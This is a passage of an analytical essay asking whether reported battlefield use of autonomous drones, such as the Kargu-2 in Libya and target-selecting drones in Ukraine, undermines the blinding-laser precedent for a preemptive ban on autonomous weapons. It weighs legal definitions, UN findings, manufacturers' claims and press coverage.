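# Does battlefield use of autonomous drones end the case for a preemptive ban?

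## What a preemptive ban is and how the blinding laser ban came about

A preemptive ban is a treaty prohibition that states agree to before a weapon comes into use. Most weapons treaties have followed a weapon's use, as when states prohibited poison gas in 1925 after armies had used it in the First World War. For more than a decade, campaigners have asked states to preemptively ban autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. They have done so mainly through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that deals with particular weapons in separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

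In October 1995, states adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol is the campaigners' favourite precedent, cited as proof that governments can outlaw a weapon before it harms anyone. That argument has looked weaker since 2021, when a UN report on Libya described the Kargu-2 drone as a lethal autonomous weapon, and since Russia and Ukraine began to fly drones that do more of their own targeting. Whether a ban now comes too late depends partly on which weapons count as autonomous and partly on what states achieved in 1995.

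### Which weapons count as autonomous

In 2015, Human Rights Watch addressed a memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*, to CCW delegates about "fully autonomous weapons", which would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". It said that such weapons "do not exist yet". Meaningful human control is the degree of human judgement over an attack that supporters of a ban want the law to require, though they have never settled exactly how much that is.

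The US Department of Defense uses a broader definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The quality of human control is not part of the definition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article that defends the legality of these weapons, calls this the predominant view and points out that it includes the automatic guns warships have used against incoming missiles for decades, missiles that home on radar, and many loitering munitions. A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and then destroys itself by flying into a target. Either a person or software may choose the target.

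The Israeli Harpy shows how much the two definitions differ. It is a loitering munition from the late twentieth century, built to destroy air defences. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles there until its seeker detects a type of radar signal it is programmed to find, then dives on the source and explodes, without anyone approving that particular target. By the American test the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, so such weapons existed before the campaign against them began. Human Rights Watch maintained that no such weapon existed in 2015. That can be true only if the Harpy's crew keep meaningful control by choosing the area, the time and the kind of object it may strike.

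That reading is defensible, since a transmitting air-defence radar is almost always a military target. But it makes the date of first use depend on how much control a person must have, which is the point in dispute. A government can use the broad definition to argue that it is too late for a preemptive ban, while a campaigner can use the narrow one to argue that there is still time.

### Three senses of "preemptive"

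The word "preemptive" has no fixed meaning either. Speakers at the 1995 conference and writers on its result described the laser ban in different ways. Chile hoped that the conference would prohibit "the development of inhumane technologies", which would be a ban before development. After the protocol was adopted, China welcomed the prohibition of a weapon "before it had actually been used". Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the negotiations. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), she also described a ban before first use, the first since states renounced small exploding bullets in 1868.

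Others asked only that a ban come before a weapon was widely used. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published the month the conference opened, urged states to act before the weapons' "widespread acceptance and use". Ann Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, wrote afterwards in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that states had banned the weapon "before its widescale deployment". A weapon can be in development for twenty years, and even have some victims, before it is widely deployed.

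### From science fiction to a treaty

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but made no progress for a long time. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapon objected. Doswald-Beck recalls that most of the others thought the weapon was science fiction.

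The ICRC began to search military journals for signs of such weapons, found them, and called four meetings of experts:

- In June 1989 laser engineers, eye specialists, psychologists and lawyers considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons, and whether a legal rule was possible.
- In May and June 1990 a smaller group studied the technology and its effects on the eye.
- In November 1990 surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that it was no worse than the rest and better than death.
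- In April 1991 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, took up the law with some of the scientists. They split on whether existing law already forbade blinding, but a large majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new CCW protocol the sensible place for it.

Much of the urgency came from a forecast that blinding lasers would become cheap and spread widely. Experts at the later meetings called proliferation "inevitable" if development continued, because the weapons would be light and easy to carry. According to the 1991 report, advanced armies would be the only ones to have them for at most 20 or 30 years. The ICRC told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle" and that large-scale manufacture and export were about to begin. That price was a guess about the cost under mass production. The most advanced American model,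 the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System, was to cost between $85,000 and $100,000 each, and Human Rights Watch itself listed cost and weight among the remaining obstacles to the weapons.

France requested the conference in 1993 because of landmines, and the agenda left room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and the United States was the only delegation to oppose any protocol on the subject. That spring, the Chinese company Norinco showed a tripod-mounted laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main applications. Doswald-Beck thought the display helped the campaign because ministries could no longer believe that the problem was decades away.

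American policy changed within months. Human Rights Watch published details of ten US laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 31 August the Army signed a contract for fifty Laser Countermeasure Systems. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations on a ban. The Pentagon cancelled the system on 5 October, the day delegates in Vienna settled the text. Peters reports that Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war, and one of Perry's officials said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

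States adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. The ICRC then repeated the claim that no other weapon since 1868 had been banned before it reached the battlefield, in a press release that appears in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

### What the text prohibits

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind a person who is looking with the naked eye or through glasses or contact lenses, whether blinding is the weapon's only purpose in combat or one of several. It also forbids states from transferring such weapons to anyone. The wording on multiple purposes settled a dispute over "specifically". France took the word to mean "exclusively", which would have allowed any blinding weapon with a second purpose. The American delegation read it more broadly, and the ICRC insisted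 that the text spell out the broader meaning.

Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions, including training their armed forces, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to a visual acuity below 20/200. A person with such vision cannot make out at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200 feet.

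The protocol still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and burn out electronic sensors. They may also use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Vice reported that American and British troops used such lasers in Iraq and Afghanistan, where in 2009 "friendly fire" from lasers blinded an American soldier in one eye. The protocol also does not forbid states to develop, build or stockpile blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four states objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

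The text is weakest on lasers aimed at binoculars. The beam passes through the glass without damaging it, gains intensity and burns the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it, while Peters regards the clause on optical equipment as a significant loophole. In November 1995 a US Army lawyer went further and suggested that states had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier. Perry rejected that reading the following May.

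### Why forbid blinding where killing is lawful?

In 1988, US Army lawyers found laser injuries "more humane" than those from comparable weapons. They argued roughly that soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so it seems perverse to forbid blinding them.

The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a set of questions and answers from before the conference, disputes the comparison with ordinary weapons. About 60 per cent of war casualties survive and recover fully, whereas nobody recovers from a destroyed retina. The ICRC also argued that lasers would not replace bullets, because an attacker a kilometre away cannot tell whether the beam has worked and would shoot as well. A blinded target could not take cover or shoot back. The ICRC expected just as many deaths and many more blind people, left in "near total dependence on others".

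Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* calls that last claim a jaundiced view of disabled people, millions of whom lead productive lives, and warns that a ban on one technology may push armies towards deadlier ones. The criticism weakens the ICRC's picture of blindness. It does much less to weaken the point about bullets following the beam, which can support the ban without any claim that death is preferable. But that point was still a prediction about tactics, and as late as July 1995 the US Army had not worked out how it would use the weapons.

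### The five parallels of 2015

The objection to autonomous weapons is about who decides to kill, and the wounds they cause may be no different from those of other weapons. Human Rights Watch accepted this difference from blinding lasers in its 2015 memorandum but found five concerns common to both campaigns.

The Martens Clause dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. In cases no treaty covers, it leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers think humanity and conscience are independent standards that can make a weapon unlawful, while others use them to interpret existing rules. Human Rights Watch argued that blinding lasers went against both because of the injury they cause, and that autonomous weapons would do so by killing without human compassion or moral judgement. As evidence, it cited a European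 Parliament resolution that condemned blinding in the language of the clause. It dated the resolution to June 1995, but the Parliament passed it in November, after states had adopted the protocol. The clause had come up earlier, at the ICRC's expert meeting in 1991.

Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons are only loosely comparable in the danger they pose to civilians. Human Rights Watch expected autonomous weapons to have trouble telling civilians from fighters, and quoted what several delegations said in 1995 about civilian suffering. But the ICRC had found it hard to win support for the laser ban because lasers are not indiscriminate. Officials readily agreed to protect civilians but resisted limits on what soldiers may do to one another.

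The concern about proliferation applies more closely to autonomous weapons. The memorandum cited the old warnings about cheap lasers alongside an open letter of July 2015, in which more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The case for legal clarity also applies. Sweden believed that blinding was already unlawful and Argentina saw a gap in the law, but both could support a specific rule that would settle the question.

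The last concern was that a ban would hold back legitimate technology. Human Rights Watch answered that since 1995 armies had continued to develop lasers to guide their weapons, and laser eye surgery had become routine. It said a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise spare self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. In 1995, however, Human Rights Watch had conceded that some laser rangefinders differed little in specification from blinding weapons, and had distinguished the two by "function, mission, and intent" rather than by technical features.

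Human Rights Watch also acknowledged in the memorandum that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class and might. It saw this as a reason for greater urgency. Sceptics, including the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, have cited such differences as reasons to doubt that the laser ban is a good precedent for autonomous weapons.

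### Had anyone used blinding lasers before 1995?

In 2015, Human Rights Watch described the laser ban as covering "a weapon still in development" and wrote that blinding lasers "have never been produced or used in armed conflict". The record before 1995 is less clear-cut than this account suggests.

Development was well along. American companies had worked on laser weapons since the mid-1970s, the United States had spent more than $400 million by some estimates, and at least five systems existed as prototypes. Two of them, Stingray and Dazer, were sent to the 1991 Gulf War, but troops did not use them as weapons. The ICRC also repeated a 1993 trade journal report that 1,100 anti-personnel lasers were in field tests. That number is hard to reconcile with an American general's statement a year later that the country had fielded nothing except two Stingrays.

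The evidence of use is patchier. Britain fitted a "Laser Dazzle Sight" to warships in the early 1980s, and McCall (1997), in *Blinded by the Light*, calls its part in the Falklands War of 1982 the "first clear use" of blinding lasers in wartime. A British defence ministry spokesman saw no evidence that the navy had used the device in that war, but a minister later acknowledged that it had. Doswald-Beck mentions the device in a footnote to the article in which she says that states banned blinding lasers before they were used. Her claim is consistent with the footnote only if placing a weapon on ships does not count as using it, or if a laser meant to dazzle pilots is not one meant to blind them. The second distinction is weak, because a beam strong enough to dazzle at long range will blind someone closer.

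The Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s poses the most serious difficulty for calling the ban preemptive. An intelligence document in GulfLINK (1997), a Pentagon archive of declassified documents, puts Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers at more than 4,000 and treats that number as a sign that Iraq used some of the lasers specifically to injure. Another US intelligence body judged it only "highly probable" that laser eye injuries had occurred. McCall cites reports that the Iraqis had aimed Soviet-made rangefinders at Iranian soldiers. If those reports are right, Iraq was blinding soldiers with lasers years before the ban, but with instruments built for another purpose, which Article 1 does not cover. A similar instrument may have injured an American soldier who lost the sight of one eye to a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995)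 reports that the ICRC counted this soldier among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon.

So the protocol was adopted after development of blinding lasers had begun, and it does not prohibit development. It came before first use only if we count just the weapons designed to blind permanently and leave out dazzlers and converted rangefinders. Without that restriction, it was preemptive only in the sense that it came before widespread use. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch believed that no country had begun full-scale production of laser weapons or fielded them in significant numbers, and the reports of prototypes, sales leaflets and scattered injuries do not contradict that.

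## What the UN report on Libya says about the Kargu-2

The claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people in battle comes from two paragraphs in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The Panel is a small group of independent specialists who monitor UN sanctions on Libya, including an arms embargo that the Security Council imposed in 2011. Its report (S/2021/229) is 548 pages long and covers October 2019 to January 2021. Much of it is about who shipped which weapons to which side. To establish a breach of the embargo, the Panel had to show that a weapon had reached Libya, but not how it was operated there.

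In April 2019 troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, and by the end of the year the battle had reached a stalemate. Turkey, which had already supplied the government with armed drones, then sent it frigates, air defences and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced a counter-offensive, Operation Peace Storm, and by early June government forces had driven Haftar's troops away from the capital.

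The Kargu-2 was one of the Turkish weapons on the government side. It is a quadcopter that carries a small explosive charge and destroys itself by diving at its target. *KARGU*, the current product page of its Turkish state-owned manufacturer, STM, lists a weight of 7.7 kilograms, a flight time of half an hour and a range of up to 10 kilometres.

### Paragraphs 63 and 64

In paragraph 63 the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It listed the weapons as "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" (armed drones that a crew flies by remote control) "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with "other loitering munitions". Read strictly, the "or" could mean that remotely piloted aircraft made all of these attacks. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd phrase for a weapon acting alone, although it may mean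 only that the attackers were far away.

It is unclear which autonomous weapons the Panel meant. Its list of arms for the government side includes the radar-hunting Harpy, which counts as autonomous under the American definition. The Harpy would fit paragraph 64 fairly well, because the Panel there credits autonomous weapons and piloted drones with defeating Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which use radar. Some of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in Libya may therefore have been of a type that dates from the 1980s.

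The Panel then stated that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". This describes what the weapons could do, but does not establish that any crew attacked without a link. Even without a link, a person could still have chosen the target. In terminal guidance, a person picks out a vehicle on a screen and software steers the drone into it after the signal drops. A person can also type in a location. In 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX described the Kargu as able to "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates", according to Biometric Update's *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio*. The word "find" suggests that the Panel meant software that searches for targets by itself, but the Panel did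 not explain what the software searched for or how it distinguished fighters from other people.

Readers have misunderstood the Panel's phrase "These suffered significant casualties" in paragraph 64, which follows a description of the defeat of the Pantsir systems. "These" appears to mean the Pantsirs, because the rest of the sentence explains that they took losses even when their crews used cameras to avoid jamming. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge that applies the phrase to Haftar's forces and attributes the casualties to the drone attacks. On the more natural reading, the passage gives no casualty figure and does not state that autonomous weapons hurt anyone.

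The two paragraphs give no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. Their only date is for Serraj's announcement, which is probably why so many articles put the attack in March 2020. The Panel was much more exact when it had the evidence. It recorded that an attack at Qasr Bin Ghashir killed 17 civilians at about 10 p.m. on 3 June 2020, and it admitted that its images were too coarse to identify the weapon. It also examined several possible violations of the laws of war. But Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the Panel did not say whether anyone had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

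### What the Panel's account rests on

A single footnote lists the sources for the Panel's whole account of how the war changed: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. The Panel does not link any of these to the sentence about programming. Pandemic restrictions limited its members' travel, and they visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the battle. Turkey either did not answer their enquiries about arms shipments or replied without detail.

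The text refers readers to annex 30 for the Kargu-2. This annex is one of a series of one-page infographics presenting the Panel's evidence of embargo violations, so it supports the finding that Turkey sent the drone to Libya, not a finding about how a crew used it. The Panel's table of violations lists the transfer under 27 May 2020, two months into the offensive, but that is when the Panel identified it, and the drone may have arrived earlier. Both the table and the annex call the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition", while the more alarming label comes from the narrative paragraphs.

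The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022), which covers the following year, mentions neither the Kargu-2 nor autonomous weapons in its summary.

### The headlines of May and June 2021

The passage attracted little attention from March 2021 until late May, when David Hambling wrote about it in New Scientist and Zachary Kallenborn did so in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, put his main point conditionally, writing that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon that used artificial intelligence (quoted in WRVO, 2021).

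That qualification about artificial intelligence matters because it sets the Kargu-2 apart from older weapons like the Harpy. In the article that Rešlová reprints, Kallenborn explains that a child in the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. The Kargu-2 is also small enough to use against individual people, which the Harpy is not meant for.

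Some of the coverage left out these conditions. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) kept "if confirmed", but omitted the word "remotely" when it quoted the Panel as writing that the Kargu-2 may have "hunted down and ... engaged" soldiers. Aviation Week stated in a headline that Turkish drones had attacked Libyan forces "in autonomous mode". The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* attributed the words "autonomous mode" to the UN report, but they do not appear in paragraph 63 or 64. Business Insider went furthest, with a headline about a "rogue killer drone" that had hunted down a person "without being instructed to". Nothing in the two paragraphs suggests that a drone disobeyed anyone, and even a fully autonomous attack would have followed a crew's decision to program and launch the weapon.

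WRVO and Al-Monitor were more careful, reporting that the Panel had not specified whether anyone died. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, treated the use of autonomous weapons there as established.

### The maker's account

STM's publicity had encouraged the suspicion. The company advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" and listed a "person" among the possible targets. It also said the drone could be used in autonomous or manual mode. Turkish Minute reported that STM's then chief executive, Murat İkinci, told the newspaper Hürriyet in 2020 that the Kargu had facial recognition. According to the same article, in the standard mode an operator up to six miles away controls the drone directly, and the drone locks on after a target is sighted.

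After the headlines appeared, İkinci's successor, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks by itself. He told Nikkei Asia, in remarks relayed by The EurAsian Times, that a strike requires "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel it at any time before the attack. He said the software only navigates and distinguishes between humans, animals and vehicles. On autonomous weapons, he said "we are not there yet".

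Ismail Demir, then Turkey's chief defence procurement official, gave a somewhat different denial. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field". But he insisted that Turkish forces never attack a target they have not identified with complete certainty, and that a person always gives the final order. Güleryüz suggested that the technology was not ready, while Demir said that it was and that Turkey chose not to use it. Neither was a neutral witness, since the Panel had just found that Turkey was breaking the embargo and STM hoped to sell the drone in Asia.

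STM now states that the strike is "fully performed by the operator". This describes the current product, so it does not show how someone configured a drone in Libya in 2020. The company also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. It has described a newer Kargu with a sensor that homes in on radio signals as fully autonomous, while reporting that an operator controlled the test strike.

Güleryüz himself says that the Kargu-2 can steer itself and has software that can tell a person from a vehicle. It would not need much more to attack without an operator. The operator's button may be a safeguard that a programmer could remove without changing the aircraft. This makes the Panel's claim about the drone's capability more believable, but also very hard to check.

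### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya during the fighting of 2020. The Panel recorded the transfer and named Turkey as the supplier, and Güleryüz and Demir denied claims about how the drone attacks but did not deny that it was there. Crews probably also used it in combat, though the evidence for that is mainly the Panel's own account.

The drone could probably attack without a link to its operator, if this includes finishing a dive at a target someone has already selected. STM's advertising and the lock-on function both suggest this. It is less certain that the version in Libya could search an area and select a target itself. The Panel evidently thought it could, and Demir conceded that Turkey could field such a capability, but Güleryüz denied it and the Panel published no technical evidence. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do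 Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the website of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, criticizes the "scant technical detail" and judges that the drones were probably "not quite killer robots". It also treats programming a drone in advance as a form of human control.

Nobody has shown that a Kargu-2 chose a person and attacked without anyone's approval. Kallenborn, who came closest to believing it, said in The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) that the UN report "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone acting autonomously harmed someone. This is a fair reading of what the Panel seems to have thought, but it is much weaker as evidence of what happened, because the Panel did not describe any specific incident. Kallenborn was more cautious in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science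 fiction* (2021), acknowledging that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, only that it could.

Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that someone could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but saw no proof that anyone had. McDonald added that government forces were firing howitzers and long-range missiles in the same offensive, so it would be hard to attribute any particular death to a drone. Ulrike Franke, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, told The New York Times that the Panel had not established how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it or what effect it had. Franke also doubted that the episode was a turning point, because armies had used loitering munitions in several earlier wars and several manufacturers already claimed that theirs could act autonomously.

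Some circumstantial evidence supports an autonomous attack. The Panel recorded that Haftar's side had obtained an anti-drone gun by March 2020. Such guns usually jam a drone's radio signals, which would give a crew a reason to prefer a weapon that did not need a link. This does not show that anyone used an autonomous mode.

Nasu considers the search for a first victim misguided, because the legal question is whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war in the conditions where its users deployed it. The Panel described attacks on retreating troops, some of whom might have been wounded or trying to surrender. A drone that can detect a dropped rifle could perhaps avoid attacking a soldier who throws one away, but it might not detect that someone is unconscious or too badly hurt to let go of a weapon. Nasu thinks commanders could still use such drones lawfully by restricting them to areas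 without civilians, provided the drones can avoid attacking people who have surrendered or can no longer fight.

### Why wreckage cannot settle the question

An investigator who found the remains of a Kargu-2 beside a dead fighter could identify the model from the casing and perhaps trace the shipment from a serial number. If the camera and processor had survived the explosion, they might show that the drone was able to recognise people. None of this would reveal whether an operator had triggered the attack. As Kallenborn wrote in the article that Rešlová reprints, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." Both modes use the same airframe, camera and explosive, and they can leave the same damage.

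Even intact software would show only which modes were available, unless it had kept a log of the flight. Better evidence would have to come from outside the debris, such as operator commands that the ground station might have stored or a recording of its radio traffic with the drone. A lack of radio traffic would still be ambiguous, since an operator could have chosen the target before losing the signal. The crew could say what they had programmed the drone to do, and written orders might confirm it. The forces that launched the drone or the government that supplied it would hold nearly all of this evidence, and the Panel cited none of it in paragraphs 63 and 64.

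## How far drones in Ukraine choose their own targets

The evidence about drones in Ukraine is far better than the evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya. Both armies have collected each other's wreckage since 2022, and soldiers, officials and manufacturers talk to reporters. With most of the drones they describe, a pilot either flies the drone all the way to the target or picks the target and lets software fly the last stretch, so these drones are not autonomous weapons. But since 2023 some reports have described drones that chose what to attack, and one such drone reportedly killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

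### A scale of autonomy

These drones differ mainly in how late a person can still decide what they will hit:

- A pilot may steer the drone by its camera until the moment of impact. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of armed ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. It was the first fully unmanned operation of the war, yet people steered the machines by remote control.
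- In terminal guidance, software takes over the steering once the pilot has locked onto a target. Russia's mass-produced Molniya attack drone normally works like this.
- In autonomous target selection, a person chooses an area or a destination, and software decides what to strike there. Ukrainian specialists believe that Russia's V2U drone does this.

A soldier using terminal guidance has seen the target and decided to attack it, while a soldier using autonomous target selection may never find out what the drone hit.

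A drone's label is a poor guide to where it belongs on this scale. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and its military often calls any unmanned system "autonomous", according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, works at CSIS and is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government.

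### Why jamming favours autonomy

Most small attack drones need a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Defenders jam this link, often close to the target, so the pilot may lose the video seconds before impact. With terminal guidance, the drone no longer needs the link once the pilot has locked onto a target.

Jamming can cut the link before the pilot has found a target. One solution is to control the drone through an optical fibre, which keeps a person in charge, but the cable adds weight and shortens the flight. The other is to let software find the target. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, traces this change in Russia's V2U drone. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for a mobile network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those recovered in October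 and November had no communications equipment. This leaves no link for an enemy to jam, but it also means the crew cannot call off the attack.

Ukraine is also short of soldiers. It faces a larger army and wants to take its people out of direct combat. CSIS found that troops can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

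### How much terminal guidance helps

According to the 2025 CSIS study, drones that can steer themselves, including over the last stretch of the flight, succeed in about 70 to 80 per cent of attacks, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones that cannot. Crews using self-steering drones often need one or two per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures express one estimate in two ways. If 12 per cent of drones succeed, a crew will use about eight on average for each success, and if 75 per cent succeed, it will use between one and two. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. Its summary does not explain how successes were counted. According to the study, Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point. The true gain may be smaller,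 but it would have to be far smaller for an army to lose interest.

The improvement comes from software taking over the steering, and a person can still make every decision to attack, so none of this measures what an army gains by letting software choose the target.

Dubovyk's *CIA Director* (2026) reports that John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said Ukraine's AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to between 20 and 30 minutes. It is hard to know how much of that drop is due to AI, because drones of all kinds already caused roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties by May 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), and people piloted most of them.

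### From the KUB to the Saker Scout, 2022–2023

Russia's KUB, a loitering munition, caused the first alarm. In March 2022, photographs circulated of one that had apparently come down in Kyiv. Its maker, ZALA Aero, had advertised AI that could recognise targets, and some commentators wondered whether an autonomous weapon had reached Ukraine. The photographs were decent evidence that Russia had used the KUB, but not of how its crew had chosen a target.

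There is more evidence about the Lancet, a loitering munition that the same company makes and that Russia has used far more heavily. Usually, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, the crew there selects a target, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and images. One operator described switching on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach, which would be terminal guidance.

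Some Lancets may not do even this much. ZALA said the weapon had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and implied in its publicity that AI had guided the attack. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like the result of a person steering. They had no obvious reason to play down a Russian weapon's abilities, so their doubts deserve some weight.

In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukraine's Saker Scout, a quadcopter with software to recognise military equipment, had carried out attacks on a small scale without human oversight. This would be autonomous target selection, but the evidence was mainly the manufacturer's own claim. The CSIS study of early 2025 concluded instead that, in Ukrainian practice generally, full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" and people still decided whether to attack. Bondar said much the same about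 "killer robots" in an interview for Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. The study could have missed a few trials, or the people interviewed for it may not have counted them.

### The "Terminator mode" test of 2024

An account of one such trial came out in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy event that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front about two years earlier in a fully autonomous "Terminator mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

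The test took place near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Sizov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, reports that the drones lost contact with their operator when they entered a set area, then searched it and attacked without anyone's approval. Afterwards the Ukrainians found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The technology did not come into wide use.

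If this is accurate, software was choosing and killing soldiers two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. But the public account depends on a supplier of the technology, speaking at a promotional event long after the test. The deaths were also inferred from what lay in the area later, and other weapons could have caused some of the damage because Chasiv Yar was so heavily fought over. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treats the test as unconfirmed, which seems right.

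### The Molniya and the V2U

Bondar writes that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone now has basic AI functions. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. It first appeared in battle in May 2024. Early versions reportedly cost about $300 each, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet drone. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets.

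Once the operator of an ordinary Molniya has locked onto a target, the drone's software follows it as a moving shape that stands out from the background, and continues if the signal drops. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a bus, so the operator has to do that when picking the target. Illia, a Ukrainian soldier, complained to AI Frontiers that AI guidance "locks onto a target regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not".

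The distance at which the operator hands control to the software also matters, because a longer approach leaves more time for a civilian to come near the target after the operator has decided to attack. Target-recognition software in Ukraine could once lock on from about 300 metres. By early 2025 the average in combat was one kilometre, and two kilometres were possible in good conditions.

Russia has also tried to put AI on larger drones. In *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*, Bondar cites Ukrainian military sources who reported in December 2024 that Russia had begun to equip its long-range Shahed-136 with AI. It is unclear from that report alone whether the software chooses targets or only helps with navigation.

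Russia's V2U is the stronger candidate for autonomous target selection. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare, warned that Russian drones were finding and striking targets without an operator. By April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in the V2U. This was a marked change from the year before, but the earlier study was about Ukraine's drones. The judgement relies on Ukrainian examination of captured drones. These had the computing power to recognise vehicles and people, and the later versions had no means of receiving orders.

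Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The drones may have chosen a target that nobody had assigned them, but drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. The drones from October and November are better evidence that nobody could intervene, but their hardware does not show what any of them attacked.

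### The Zaporizhzhia strike

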